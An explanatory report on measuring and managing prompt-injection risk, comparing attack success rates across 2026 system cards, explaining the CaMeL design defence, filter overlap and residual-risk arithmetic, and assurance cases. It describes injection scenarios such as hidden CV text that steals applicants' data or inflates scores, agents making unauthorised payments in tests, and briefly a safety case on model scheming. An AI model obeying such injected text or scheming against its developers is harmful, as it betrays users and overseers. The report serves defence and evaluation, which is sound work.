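In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever get a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. Researchers try to detect injections, train models to prioritise real instructions over instruction-like text in data, and mark the data so that the model can recognise it. David C objects that all three methods try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make. They can make an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out.

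David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The recruitment assistant can send invitations and an applicant can't, so an applicant who wants an invitation has a reason to trick the assistant into sending one. Developers can mitigate an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He wants the people who own the risk to know that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove.

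Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he also expects a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if they don't design those applications with prompt injection in mind. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had defences, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

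This is an argument about how models work, and it is consistent with either a high or a very low rate of successful attacks. A very low rate may be all that an application's owner needs if a successful injection would do little harm.

### Results in the newest system cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. On every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant than Opus 5. According to the card, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A user who asks for something harmful poses a different problem from a stranger who hides text in a document, so a team should not treat resistance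 to one as evidence about the other.

The results for Opus 5 give a rough idea of how well Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection, since Opus 5.5 did about as well or better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results on a benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. An attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance of at least one success within 15. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

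OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, also reports a Gray Swan test. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's early-2026 competitions, in which the target agents wrote code, operated a computer or used other tools. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

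GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent in one company's card and 27.0 per cent in the other's, on tests from the same outside firm with the same number of attempts. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures can come from later versions of a model than the one it launched. Because the same model's scores differ by seven percentage points between the cards, Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as safe. The comparison between Astra and Sol within OpenAI's card is much sounder.

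OpenAI also ran its own tests. One used GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses. Another gave an agent a web-browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. For the GPT-Red test, OpenAI reported the share of attacks resisted, and the table shows the share that succeeded.

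| Test in OpenAI's card | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | Successful attacks, averaged over single queries | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Message board | Runs in which the agent followed the improper instructions | 0.52 of runs (52%) | 0% |

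Astra did better than Sol in every row, which is good evidence of progress. But Sol's failure rates range from under 4 per cent to over 50, and a seller could truthfully quote any of them as the model's rate of failure. OpenAI designed the message board to provoke bad behaviour and repeatedly revised it to do so, so the 52 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often Sol would obey a stranger's text in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly warns that finding no failures in its tests of Astra does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

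Gray Swan has also begun to publish results that no model developer paid for. It funds its public Frontier Hazard Tracker itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Across 15 different attacks, the chance of compromise was 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia's model ranked last even though Gray Swan has developed other safety tests jointly with Nvidia. Open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

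These differences are large enough that the choice of model is itself a control, and a team that changes models has to reassess its coverage label. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, repetitive work such as screening thousands of CVs. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most capable models in tests with adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence. It was less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through a graphical interface.

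None of these results shows how well the recruitment assistant would resist prompt injection. Gray Swan's tests in OpenAI's card check whether injected text can lead an agent to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. An applicant may inject text only to get a higher score. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious actions could still give a candidate a higher score because of an injected line of praise, and the published rates would not show this.

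### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can usually try again, which raises the overall chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an earlier Gray Swan test that used "very strong" attacks. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, from a February 2026 system card, in which the attacker made up to 200 attempts.

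| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, safeguards off | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark of 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark of 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

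Only the last two rows come from the same test, so only they show one model improving on another. Each of the other rows compares few attempts with many. The result for Opus 4.5 after one attempt might justify the label "strong" in an inventory, but few people would use that word for a defence that fails 63 per cent of the time against an attacker who keeps trying.

Both rows for Opus 4.6 show results without safeguards. All 200 attempts failed in the coding environment, but most attackers with 200 attempts would have got through the graphical one. Anthropic says browsers are difficult partly because an agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker could exploit each of these actions. A label for "Opus 4.6" that omits what the agent was doing is therefore almost useless.

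The relevant number of attempts depends on the application. If the recruitment firm accepts one CV per verified applicant for each vacancy, a single applicant gets few attempts. If anyone can submit unlimited CVs under invented names, the results for 100 or 200 attempts are more relevant. Limiting submissions would then help security even though it doesn't change the model.

Readers also need to know whether a success rate is a share of attempts or of test environments. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten simulated workplaces, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 1 per cent, but the attacker could have compromised anywhere from one workplace to all ten, depending on how the successes were spread. In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. That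 share can be small even if the attacker succeeded at least once in most environments.

### What the safeguards contributed

Some system cards report the same test with the developer's safeguards on and off, which comes close to measuring what the added defences achieve. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, VentureBeat found that 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded with safeguards off and 0.5 per cent with them on. The safeguards stopped about 98 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

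Safeguards did much less for Opus 4.6 in graphical computer use. They reduced the attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6 per cent to 57.1 per cent, a reduction of just over a quarter. The success rate can therefore still be high with safeguards on, particularly when the attacker can keep trying. The models, tests and safeguards all differ between the February and May results, so the comparison doesn't prove that the safeguards improved between those months.

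Opus 5 did better still in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic obtained this result with added protections in its own software. By the same calculation as for AIUC-1's tests, the result is still consistent with an agent that is vulnerable in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

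PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic called an earlier attack success rate of 1 per cent a "meaningful risk" and did not consider the problem solved. That rate was for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques.

The recruitment team also needs to check whether its assistant would have these protections. The result with safeguards on is for Anthropic's product. A developer who builds a separate application on the same model may not get the protections, and if so, the result with safeguards off is the better guide. An inventory row that cites a system card should record which result it uses.

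### Old results against new attacks

A low success rate may only mean that the tester used weak attacks. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, showed this in its January 2025 evaluation of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. It tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks in settings such as an office, a bank and a travel agency. The strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The institute's testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

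The agent was the same in both cases. A team that had filed the first result would have recorded the agent as fairly resistant, and could not have told from the figure how fragile it was. The institute also repeated attacks, because a model can respond differently to identical text. The average attack success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and rates measured on it don't show how Opus 5.5 or Astra would perform. The lesson about testing has held up better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) found that adaptive attackers could defeat most of the 12 published defences it tested, although many were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

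Developers face a related problem when they test a model on the attacks they trained it against. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to measure its resistance to injection, so the 0.21 per cent partly reflects training against the same attacker. For jailbreaks, OpenAI checked for this effect by generating half of the test prompts with an attacker not used in training, but its card describes no such split for prompt injection. The Gray Swan result of 8.5 per cent is therefore the more informative of the two for readers concerned about unfamiliar attackers.

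Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. Two models that both score 99 per cent on such a test may differ a little or a lot in how well they resist injection, so a team should prefer a recent test that some good models still fail.

### Filters and restrictions

The results so far measure whether a model obeys injected text, with or without filters around it. The deterministic safeguards that David C recommends instead restrict what happens if the model obeys.

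An instruction to the model doesn't necessarily restrict what it does. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplace software, where vague requests and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It then repeated the tests with a written policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. Astra's rate of sending data where it shouldn't go barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent.

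These tests concern an agent's errors more than deliberate attacks, but they show what a written policy can achieve. The policy lowered most of the rates, sometimes by a lot, but some failures remained because compliance still depended on the model. If program code instead withholds the payment tool until the user clicks "approve", the model cannot pay through that tool without approval, however badly it misapplies the policy.

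Permissions are the simplest restriction of this kind. They work well when an agent never needs a particular power, but the recruitment assistant needs both to read CVs and to send invitations. The team wants to allow both while preventing a CV from determining who gets an invitation or what it contains. This requires control over how data moves between the steps of a task, which security engineers call information flow control. The software labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and blocks any action that would break a rule about them. PYMNTS names Microsoft's FIDES as one such design, intended to prevent indirect injection deterministically.

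### How CaMeL works

The best-known example of a design-based defence is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). David C counts the paper among the first major publications on mitigating injection through design. CaMeL separates the model that plans a task from the model that reads untrusted text.

Suppose a recruiter writes, "Find the applicant with the most years of experience and send an invitation for Tuesday." CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

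1. A first model, called the privileged model, receives the recruiter's request and a description of the tools. It does not see any CV. It writes a short program that fetches the CVs, extracts the years of experience from each, picks the highest number and sends an invitation to that applicant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the CVs from the database.
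3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads each CV and returns the years of experience as a number. It has no tools, and it cannot send free text back to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, which states where the value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. If the program combines two values, the result inherits the restrictions of both.
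5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the team's security policies. One policy might allow invitations only to the address in the applicant's own database entry. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the recruiter.

Suppose one CV contains a hidden instruction to email the other applicants' details to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no email tool. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the CV, and it never reads the instruction. The program contains no step that emails applicants' details, and the text in the CV cannot add one.

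CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot change which steps the program contains, and that data cannot flow to a tool in breach of the policies. Both guarantees hold even against new attacks, which no filter can be guaranteed to stop. They depend on the recruiter's request being trustworthy, so a recruiter who pastes text from a CV into the request would expose the privileged model to it. The interpreter must also be free of relevant errors, the tools must correctly report where data came from, and the policies must forbid the right things. Even when no forbidden flow takes place, an attacker may be able to infer some private information from what the system does.

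The guarantee doesn't cover false content. If the hidden line makes the quarantined model report 40 years of experience instead of four, the program will invite the wrong person. The policy won't block the invitation, because the recruiter asked for every step and the address is allowed. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not address attacks that only alter the text or values an application produces. Applicants have most reason to try this kind of attack on a recruitment tool.

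CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less capable. The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in force. A revised version in June reported 77 per cent, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Some tasks don't suit the design because the agent can't plan them without reading the data. For example, an agent told to "do whatever the email asks" can't write a complete program before it opens the email.

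CaMeL also has drawbacks for whoever runs the system. In the median case, it needed two to three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which makes each task slower and more expensive. Somebody has to write the policies and update them whenever the tools change, and overly strict policies would send recruiters too many approval requests.

Later work has tried to extend the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which have some of the worst results in the system cards. These agents normally look at the screen before choosing each step, so the planner would have to read untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have the planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the screen may show. Their system kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance on a standard set of computer tasks. Hostile content could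 not add steps but might still influence which branch the agent took, so the design needed further defences. It also lost much more performance than CaMeL did in AgentDojo, and a firm might reasonably prefer to keep such an agent away from untrusted content altogether.

### What would justify "strong"

A filter's "strong" label should be based on tests that attack the application using it. The recruitment team would send CVs containing hidden instructions through its assistant in the live configuration, then repeat the test with the document check off to see how much the filter contributes.

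The attacks should include some that the filter's developers have not seen, and the testers should be free to adapt to whatever the filter blocks. The testers need at least as many attempts as a real applicant could make. The team should count an attack as successful if it changes a score, since none of the published benchmarks does this. It also has to run honest CVs through the filter, including some from security specialists, because a filter that rejects everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

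The row in the inventory could then read "strong: reduced successful injections from 20 to 1 per cent within 50 attempts, September 2026" (the figures here are invented). A reader who disagrees with "strong" can still learn from the numbers. The team should repeat the test when it changes the model, the system prompt or the filter. A supplier's system card can help the team choose a model, but it is weak evidence for a label on the team's own filter, which the supplier never tested.

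A design restriction needs different evidence. It is meant to hold even when the model has been fooled, which OWASP advises teams to assume will happen, so the rate at which injections fool the model is irrelevant. The team should list every route by which the assistant can act or send data, including images that the chat window loads, and show where ordinary code enforces a limit on each. A reviewer can then test the limits directly by submitting forbidden tool calls as if a misled model had produced them, such as a request for CVs from another vacancy or an invitation addressed to a stranger. If any of these calls goes through, the restriction is not "strong", even if it blocked all the others.

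The label also has to be specific to a harm. A CaMeL-style assistant with good policies and an interpreter that passes these tests could be labelled "strong" against sending applicants' data outside the firm. It should still be labelled "gap" against CVs that inflate their own scores, unless a recruiter checks the scores against the CVs.

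## A worked example: from coverage label to residual risk

A team with test results can estimate how much harm will still get through, which a coverage label alone doesn't show. Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming mail and can send messages for them. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the model, so the firm runs two filters against prompt injection and labels that row of its inventory "partial". All figures for this assistant are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

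### What "partial" may mean

The table shows five situations that a team could honestly label "partial". In each one, attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year.

| What is partial | Situation | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of techniques | The filter recognises six of eight known techniques, but 900 attempts use the other two | 100 |
| Share of attempts | The filter stops half of all attempts, whatever the technique | 500 |
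| Share of deployments | The filter stops everything, but runs on mailboxes that receive 30% of the attempts | 300 |
| Detection without blocking | The filter flags 950 attempts and passes them all to the model | 0 |
| Delayed response | The filter quarantines 950 attempts within an hour, but the assistant has already acted on 800 of them | 150 |

The situations also need different repairs. An administrator can fix the third by changing a setting, but the first needs a better filter. MITRE's separate grades for protection, detection and response would reveal the fourth but not the unprotected mailboxes.

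The team can calculate residual risk directly only from the share of attempts. It would have to convert the other four into shares of attempts first, as in the last column.

### Two filters in a row

Let N be the number of attempts and a the share that the first filter stops. Let b be the share that the second filter stops among the attacks the first one missed. If the model obeys every injected instruction that reaches it, the number of successful injections is:

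N(1 − a)(1 − b)

With N = 1,000 and a = 0.9, the first filter lets 100 attacks through. If b is also 0.9, the second filter stops 90 of them, and 10 succeed. If b is 0.2, it stops only 20, and 80 succeed.

The seller of the second filter will probably quote its stop rate for all attacks, which can be very different from b. Suppose the second filter stops 880 of the 900 attacks that the first one stops, and 20 of the 100 that the first one misses. The seller can truthfully advertise a stop rate of 90 per cent (900 out of 1,000), but b is only 0.2. Two filters that each stop 90 per cent of these attacks could together let through anything from 0 injections, if they have no misses in common, to 100, if they miss exactly the same ones.

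Tests of real filters show this kind of overlap. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it messages. The organisers later ran their detectors on 25,323 attacks from the contest's first phase that had made the assistant call its email tool. One detector was a text classifier. Two others, one using Phi-3 and the other Phi-4, applied TaskTracker, a method that looks for changes in a language model's internal activity after it reads outside text. The last column of the table shows what each pair would have caught if their misses had been independent.

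| Pair of detectors | Caught by each alone | Caught by the pair | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker on Phi-3, TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 76.1%, 88.1% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Text classifier, TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 60.4%, 88.1% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| Text classifier, TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 60.4%, 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

Out of every 1,000 attacks, 73 got past both versions of TaskTracker, compared with the 28 expected if their misses were independent. The Phi-3 version caught about 39 per cent of the attacks that the Phi-4 version missed, roughly half its usual rate. The text classifier was much weaker alone but added almost as much to the Phi-4 version as the Phi-3 version did, probably because it works differently. A firm that chose its second filter by how well each one performed alone would have overrated the Phi-3 version.

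*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports a related principle from a telecoms practitioner, who wants one AI system to generate the guardrails and another, independent one to generate the AI they guard. He compares this to the rule that developers should not test their own work. Separate origins make shared mistakes less likely but don't rule them out, as the overlap between the text classifier and the Phi-4 version shows.

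Dependence can also help the defender. In the contest's main phase, about 12 per cent of the messages that a detector caught would otherwise have completed the attack. Under 2 per cent of the messages that escaped detection completed it. Wording that hides an instruction from a detector may also make the model less likely to follow it. If escaping detection and completing the attack had been independent, about 12,000 attacks would have succeeded, four times the actual 3,000. Part of this difference may come from the contest's levels, which used different models and defences.

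The email firm can measure b directly by running the second filter on attacks that got past the first. The test must be large, because only 100 of every 1,000 attacks get past the first filter.

### From successful injections to harm

A successful injection may do little damage. One might make the assistant send a colleague a pointless message, and another might make it send the customer list to a competitor. If half of the successful injections cause harm, the firm has 5 harmful events a year when b is 0.9 and 40 when b is 0.2.

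The firm could add containment by letting the assistant send messages without approval only to people the employee has written to before. Ordinary program code would hold any other message until the employee approves it. Suppose this cuts the harmful share from 50 to 5 per cent.

| Second filter | Successful injections | Harmful without containment | Harmful with containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
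| b = 0.2 | 80 | 40 | 4 |

With containment and the weak second filter, the firm does slightly better than it would with the strong filter alone. This result is fragile, because it would reverse if more than 6.25 per cent of the 80 successful attacks caused harm. The 5 per cent figure also has to hold for attacks that got past both filters. Their senders may be more skilled than most, and might write from the hijacked mailbox of a supplier the employee knows.

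The size of the harm matters as well as the number of events. Four leaks at £20,000 each would cost the firm £80,000, while 40 embarrassing messages at £500 each would cost £20,000. The number of attempts is another guess. If attackers made 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000, every count in the table would rise tenfold, although the filters and their label would be the same.

### An attacker who keeps trying

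An annual total doesn't show how likely one persistent attacker is to succeed. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

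In the contest, too, the success rate was lower per attempt than per team. Fewer than 1 per cent of submissions in the main phase succeeded. But on one level, which required teams to steal a figure from another email, 60 per cent of the teams that tried it against GPT-4o-mini got past the text classifier, and about 17 per cent beat all the defences combined.

### What 300 clean tests allow

Suppose the firm tests its assistant with 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, and it would be lower still if the rate were higher. The firm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

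Under a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after a run of clean tests is 3 divided by the number of tests. This gives 10 per cent for 30 tests and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because no patient has yet had a particular complication. It cites a 1983 paper by Hanley.

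At a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of success. The 300 clean tests therefore can't rule out that a persistent attacker would probably defeat the firm's assistant. They also don't show that the assistant is that weak, because 1 per cent is the upper limit, not the best estimate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using a cautious limit in further calculations can backfire. Suppose the firm had considered every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before the tests. After 300 clean tests, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts would be 100/401, or about 25 per cent. That would be a more sensible figure for planning than the 63 per cent calculated from the cautious limit.

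The starting assumption matters, since two supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the information available beforehand, which here could include results for similar assistants. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining several rule-of-three limits gives a more pessimistic result than a 95 per cent limit. The firm should therefore test the whole assistant where it can, instead of multiplying the upper limits for each part.

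### When attempts are dependent or attackers change

Both calculations treat every attempt as a separate draw with the same chance of success. Real attempts by email may depend on each other in several ways:

- **Repetition:** If an attacker sends the same message 100 times and the assistant always responds in the same way, the chance of success stays at 1 per cent.
- **Learning:** If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts have a better chance, and the total may be well above 63 per cent.
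- **Blocking:** If the firm blocks the attacker for good after five failures, the chance of success is at most about 5 per cent.

The contest results don't fit a constant chance of success per attempt. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions first, with a reported spread of 426. If that spread is a standard deviation, it would have been close to the average had every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. The much larger spread suggests that some teams succeeded quickly while others needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

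Tests can be dependent too. If the firm's 300 attacks are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the firm has in effect run ten tests. The upper limit on the success rate is then about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and it applies to ideas like those ten.

Attackers may also switch to methods that the test did not include, and repeating old tests, however many times, can't put a limit on how often these methods succeed. The contest's second phase began a few weeks after the first, with a blocklist that stopped teams from reusing earlier attacks. The original text classifier caught 60.4 per cent of the tool-calling attacks from the first phase but only 42.5 per cent of those from the second. TaskTracker on Phi-4 improved from 88.1 to 99.8 per cent. A firm that measured either detector in the first phase would have had the wrong detection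 rate for the second.

### The row as an assurance case

The calculation depends on assumptions that an inventory row normally leaves out. An assurance case records them. It is a structured argument, resting on evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter form of it, partly because traditional cases struggled with machine learning and with security. It has these main parts:

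- **Claim:** a statement about the system that is either true or false.
- **Evidence:** an observation or experiment, such as a test report.
- **Argument:** the reasons why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes the claim.
- **Side claim:** an assumption that the argument needs.
- **Defeater:** a doubt or objection that would break the argument if it were correct.

The first step is to make the claim precise. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if earlier failures don't count, so they change the claim to say that the system passed N successive tests and had no other failures. The email firm should likewise state whether any attacks succeeded before its 300 clean tests.

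The argument should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims are. For example, "both filters work, so the assistant won't leak data" is not deductive, since data might leave by a route the filters don't cover. Adding a side claim that no such route exists makes the argument deductive and gives the team another claim to check.

The next step is to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of this. The weight of the evidence is (x − y)/(x + y), where x is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and y is the probability if the claim is false. The table applies this measure to the claim that a filter stops most injections, using invented probabilities.

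| Evidence | x | y | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's website describes the filter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The filter stops a set of well-known phrases | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The filter stops most of a set of new attacks | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The supplier's website has no weight as evidence because the supplier would publish a description of a bad filter too. A label based on the presence of a feature has the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but the question is the same. In one of their examples, evidence from an earlier version of a system is worthless because the requirements have changed.

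The email firm could rewrite its "partial" row as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Email assistant version 4.2 on all staff mailboxes; both filters set to block; free sending only to known recipients; 1 October 2026 |
| Claim | No more than 10 in every 1,000 injection attempts by email make the assistant send confidential data outside the firm |
| Argument | The test ran each attack through the filters, the model and the sending rules, and counted every message that leaked data |
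| Evidence | September 2026 test of version 4.2 with 1,000 attacks by outside testers: the first filter stopped 900, the second stopped 20 of the other 100, and 4 of the remaining 80 leaked data |
| Assumptions | Real attacks resemble the test attacks; data can leave only in a message; the model, filters and rules have not changed since the test |
| Possible defeaters | The testers reworded a few ideas; the mail window loads images from outside addresses; a supplier updates a filter without notice; attackers invent a new technique |

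The test produced 4 leaks in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 10 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The claim therefore allows 10 leaks in 1,000, and the firm still has to decide whether it can tolerate that rate.

### Dealing with defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, for example because the testers only reworded a few ideas. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing 30 leaks in the last 1,000 attempts.

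*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The developer has to defeat or mitigate each defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt. The email firm could use all three responses. It could defeat the objection about reworded attacks by showing that the testers used many unrelated techniques. It could mitigate two others by turning off outside images and repeating the test after every filter update. It can't rule out a new technique, so a named manager would have to accept that doubt in writing.

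A developer can list a defeater without mitigating it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). The company had identified defeaters to its case but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that nobody can accept the residual risk while defeaters remain unmitigated. They advise other reviewers to form their own view of the residual risk before reading the developer's, to reduce bias.

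Bloomfield and Rushby suggest countering the builders' bias towards their own case by asking another team to write a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. At the email firm, two developers could spend a day trying to show that the assistant leaks more data than the claim allows. They would need only one strong defeater.

If the main claim in the finished case depends on four independent smaller claims, and the firm is 95 per cent confident in each, its confidence in all four is 0.95 to the power of 4, or about 81 per cent. The calculation is wrong if the claims share a weakness, such as one tester who both wrote the attacks and judged the results. The same problem arises with two filters that miss the same attacks.

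More elaborate calculations have also proved unreliable. In a study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for measuring confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), presents a new way to calculate it that accounts for how far the smaller claims depend on each other. Even with a better calculation, the email firm should list its remaining doubts beside the number.

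### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, can become an empty formality. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Haddon-Cave Review called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", and it missed the main dangers.

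The 30 years of flying resemble a long run of clean tests, and they were misleading for similar reasons. The aircraft had aged and the Royal Air Force was using it more heavily, so the early flights were poor evidence about the risk in 2006. Fuel leaks had also occurred in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to accept them as normal.

According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write the Nimrod's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who operated the Nimrods helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. The case left 40 per cent of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, but officials still signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

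He lists 12 faults in military safety cases, several of which could easily occur in a security inventory. Authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to argue that the equipment was safe, and the finished cases then went unused. Auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He also warns that complicated diagrams of an argument can give false comfort.

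A case in the style of Assurance 2.0 could go wrong in the same ways. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), guidance for Britain's nuclear inspectors, describes cases that make an unsupported assumption early and later treat it as fact. The email firm's assumption that data can leave only in a message could also have been treated as fact if nobody had thought of the outside images.

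Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and reprints the Nimrod faults as a warning to its inspectors.

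This is a good argument against abandoning such cases, but it doesn't show that a better format would prevent the faults. Assurance 2.0 deals most directly with the assumption of safety, because it requires authors to look for reasons they might be wrong. But a team can still fill in the defeater field mechanically, as it did with the "partial" label. The Nimrod case also shows that recording a risk as open achieves nothing if managers approve the system anyway.

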